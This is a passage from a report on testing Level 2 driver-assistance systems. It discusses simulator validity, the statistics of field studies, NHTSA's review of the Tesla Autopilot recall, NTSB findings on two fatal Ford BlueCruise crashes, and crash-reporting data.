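| Wizard-of-Oz drive | Real car, often in real traffic, with a person imitating the system | Moderate | Moderate | High, because of the modified car and hidden driver |
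| Public road with a production system | Real system and traffic, but usually with a researcher present | Low | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Long-term field study | Ordinary journeys in everyday use | Very low | That of ordinary driving | High, over months or years |

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviews 36 simulator studies and explains that most takeover research uses simulators because real roads would endanger participants and few suitable cars exist. Carmakers also want results before a system is ready. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW, describes a method for assessing a hands-free system early in its development by simulating it on real roads.

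Whether simulator results carry over to the road depends on how a tester wants to use them. A simulator has relative validity if it ranks designs in the same order as road tests do, and absolute validity if it gives the same numbers. Suppose that 4% of drivers fail with display A in a simulator and 8% with display B, while on the road the figures are 1% and 2%. The simulator results correctly show that display A is better, but a carmaker that allows at most 3% of drivers to fail would wrongly reject both. Relative validity is enough for choosing between displays, but a pass mark requires absolute validity, for which the evidence is weak.

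Results vary even between simulators. In a review of 36 studies, Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in experiments that used low-fidelity simulators and gave drivers no side task. These two features tended to occur together, so the review cannot isolate the effect of the simulator. Only eight of the studies reported a crash rate. Comparisons with real roads are even rarer. In one of them, drivers took over faster on the road than in simulators. A carmaker could check its own simulator by repeating a few of its scenarios on a track with different drivers.

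Field studies avoid the problem of carry-over, but the events that matter are rare. When no failures occur in n trials or n kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. If 100 cars each cover 15,000 km in a year, or 1.5 million km in total, without a serious failure, the true rate could be as high as one failure per 500,000 km. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 such cars would have 3,000 failures a year. Field studies are much better at recording common events. In a study of 50 drivers that the Department for Transport reviewed, some had expected their Level 2 systems to cope with blurred lane markings and sharp curves, which the systems were not designed to handle.

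### Gaps in the research on Level 2

The research reviewed by the Department for Transport is far from supporting a pass mark. Most of the real-world studies had between 20 and 100 participants, and the largest had 132. Even if all 132 had passed a test, the result would support a pass rate of no more than about 98%. None of the 59 studies reported a power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. A study that found no difference between two displays may therefore have been too small to detect one.

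The review also found problems that a larger sample would not fix. Many researchers recruited students, university staff or carmakers' employees, often through flyers or company websites. Participants usually drove once, under instructions, with a researcher watching. In some studies, the order of the tasks may have affected the results. Few studies covered a wide range of roads, weather and traffic, and only one of the 59 studies took place in Britain. The department suspects that drivers behave similarly across countries, but wants researchers to test this.

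Thirty of the 59 studies used real-world driving and 21 used simulators. This overstates the share of real-world studies in the field, because the reviewers gave them priority when choosing from 102 suitable papers.

The department warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on these findings for newer systems, especially those that start manoeuvres by themselves. In most of the existing research, drivers used systems that only kept the car in its lane and held its speed. Researchers can use studies of older systems to identify what might go wrong, such as inattention or confusion about responsibility, but not to estimate what share of drivers would stop a bad lane change in time.

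The review recommends larger and more varied samples, long-term studies and more research in which people use their own cars as they normally would.

### Tesla's recall and the limits of counting installations

The American review of Tesla's Autopilot recall shows how hard it is to judge a fix from field data alone. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* says the original investigation concluded that, in some circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Investigators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

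Tesla's remedy was a software update with stronger controls and warnings. By the end of 2025, it was installed in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers supervise Autopilot any better.

When NHTSA opened its review of the remedy in April 2024, it had reports of 20 crashes after the update and concerns from its own early tests of updated cars. Drivers can easily reverse the optional part of the remedy. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion yet.

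Twenty crashes are a reason to investigate, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of miles driven. If Autopilot had 40 such crashes in a billion miles before the update and 20 in half a billion miles after it, the count would have halved while the rate stayed the same. Tesla also released other software changes outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns, so even a real fall in the rate would be hard to attribute to the remedy. Researchers could separate these effects in a user test by giving some drivers the old software and others the new, switching off Autopilot's steering without warning, and counting how many drivers in each group stay in the lane.

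Field investigations can also correct what drivers report. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car's self-driving feature, a different system from Autopilot, was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden the feature by pressing the accelerator all the way down. NHTSA is separately investigating the feature because of crashes in which it failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Earlier in 2026 NHTSA upgraded that investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall.

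### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on selected highways while a camera monitors the driver. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last five seconds before the first crash, in San Antonio. The driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second limit in the American distraction guidelines. His glances at the road were too short for him to recognise the stopped car, but each was long enough to reset the camera system's five-second timer. He had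 received two alerts in the previous half-minute, and later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was speeding through a work zone and was probably using a phone. The camera system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen. Investigators then had another person in the same type of car look at a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded that person as paying attention to the road.

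Both crashes involved limits that a laboratory could have tested before the cars went on sale, but they also show why tests need experienced users. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in both, and in all its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes. It attributes the crashes partly to overreliance, which can grow as drivers see a system handle more situations. Testing only people who are using the system for the first time would be a poor way to detect overreliance.

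NHTSA's investigation found signs that other Ford drivers had misunderstood what their cars would do. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, because of the risk of braking for a sign or a bridge. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph, while the NTSB gives it as 65 mph and notes that the owner's manual does not mention it. NHTSA gathered reports of 32 crashes and 2,004 other incidents involving BlueCruise and similar Ford systems. It found a pattern of complaints that the car had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, which many of these drivers had not expected.

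These reports cannot show what share of owners were mistaken, because owners who knew about the limit had little reason to complain. NHTSA therefore plans to evaluate how well drivers can respond when the system reaches its limits. It moved its investigation to the engineering analysis stage in January 2025 and does not appear to have announced a final result.

### Monitoring cars in use

American carmakers must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but the reports can't be used to rank the systems, because a carmaker that does less to detect crashes will appear to have a safer system. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla has many cars with these systems on the road, but it also learns of most crashes through data that the cars transmit. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect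 these crashes. Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes from a post on a message board and of the other from the NTSB, a month after it happened.

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require automatic crash notification and a record of when the system was available, when it would not switch on, what alerts it gave and which faults occurred. Regulators would also need the distance driven with each system on to calculate rates.

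Records of ordinary driving can reveal problems long before there are enough crashes to analyze. The NTSB cites a field study of a hands-on Level 2 system in which drivers received, on average, one first warning every 3.2 miles for taking their hands off the wheel. The records alone cannot show whether drivers didn't know the rule or ignored it.

Field data are most useful for choosing what to test next. The complaints about Ford's cruise control suggest a test for a simulator or track, in which the driver is travelling at 70 mph, a stationary car appears ahead, and the system does nothing. A tester could recruit 59 owners with at least six months' experience, ask them beforehand, among other questions, what the car would do, and then count how many stop or steer round the obstacle in time. If all 59 did, that would be good evidence that at least 95% of owners like them could handle that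 situation in that setting.
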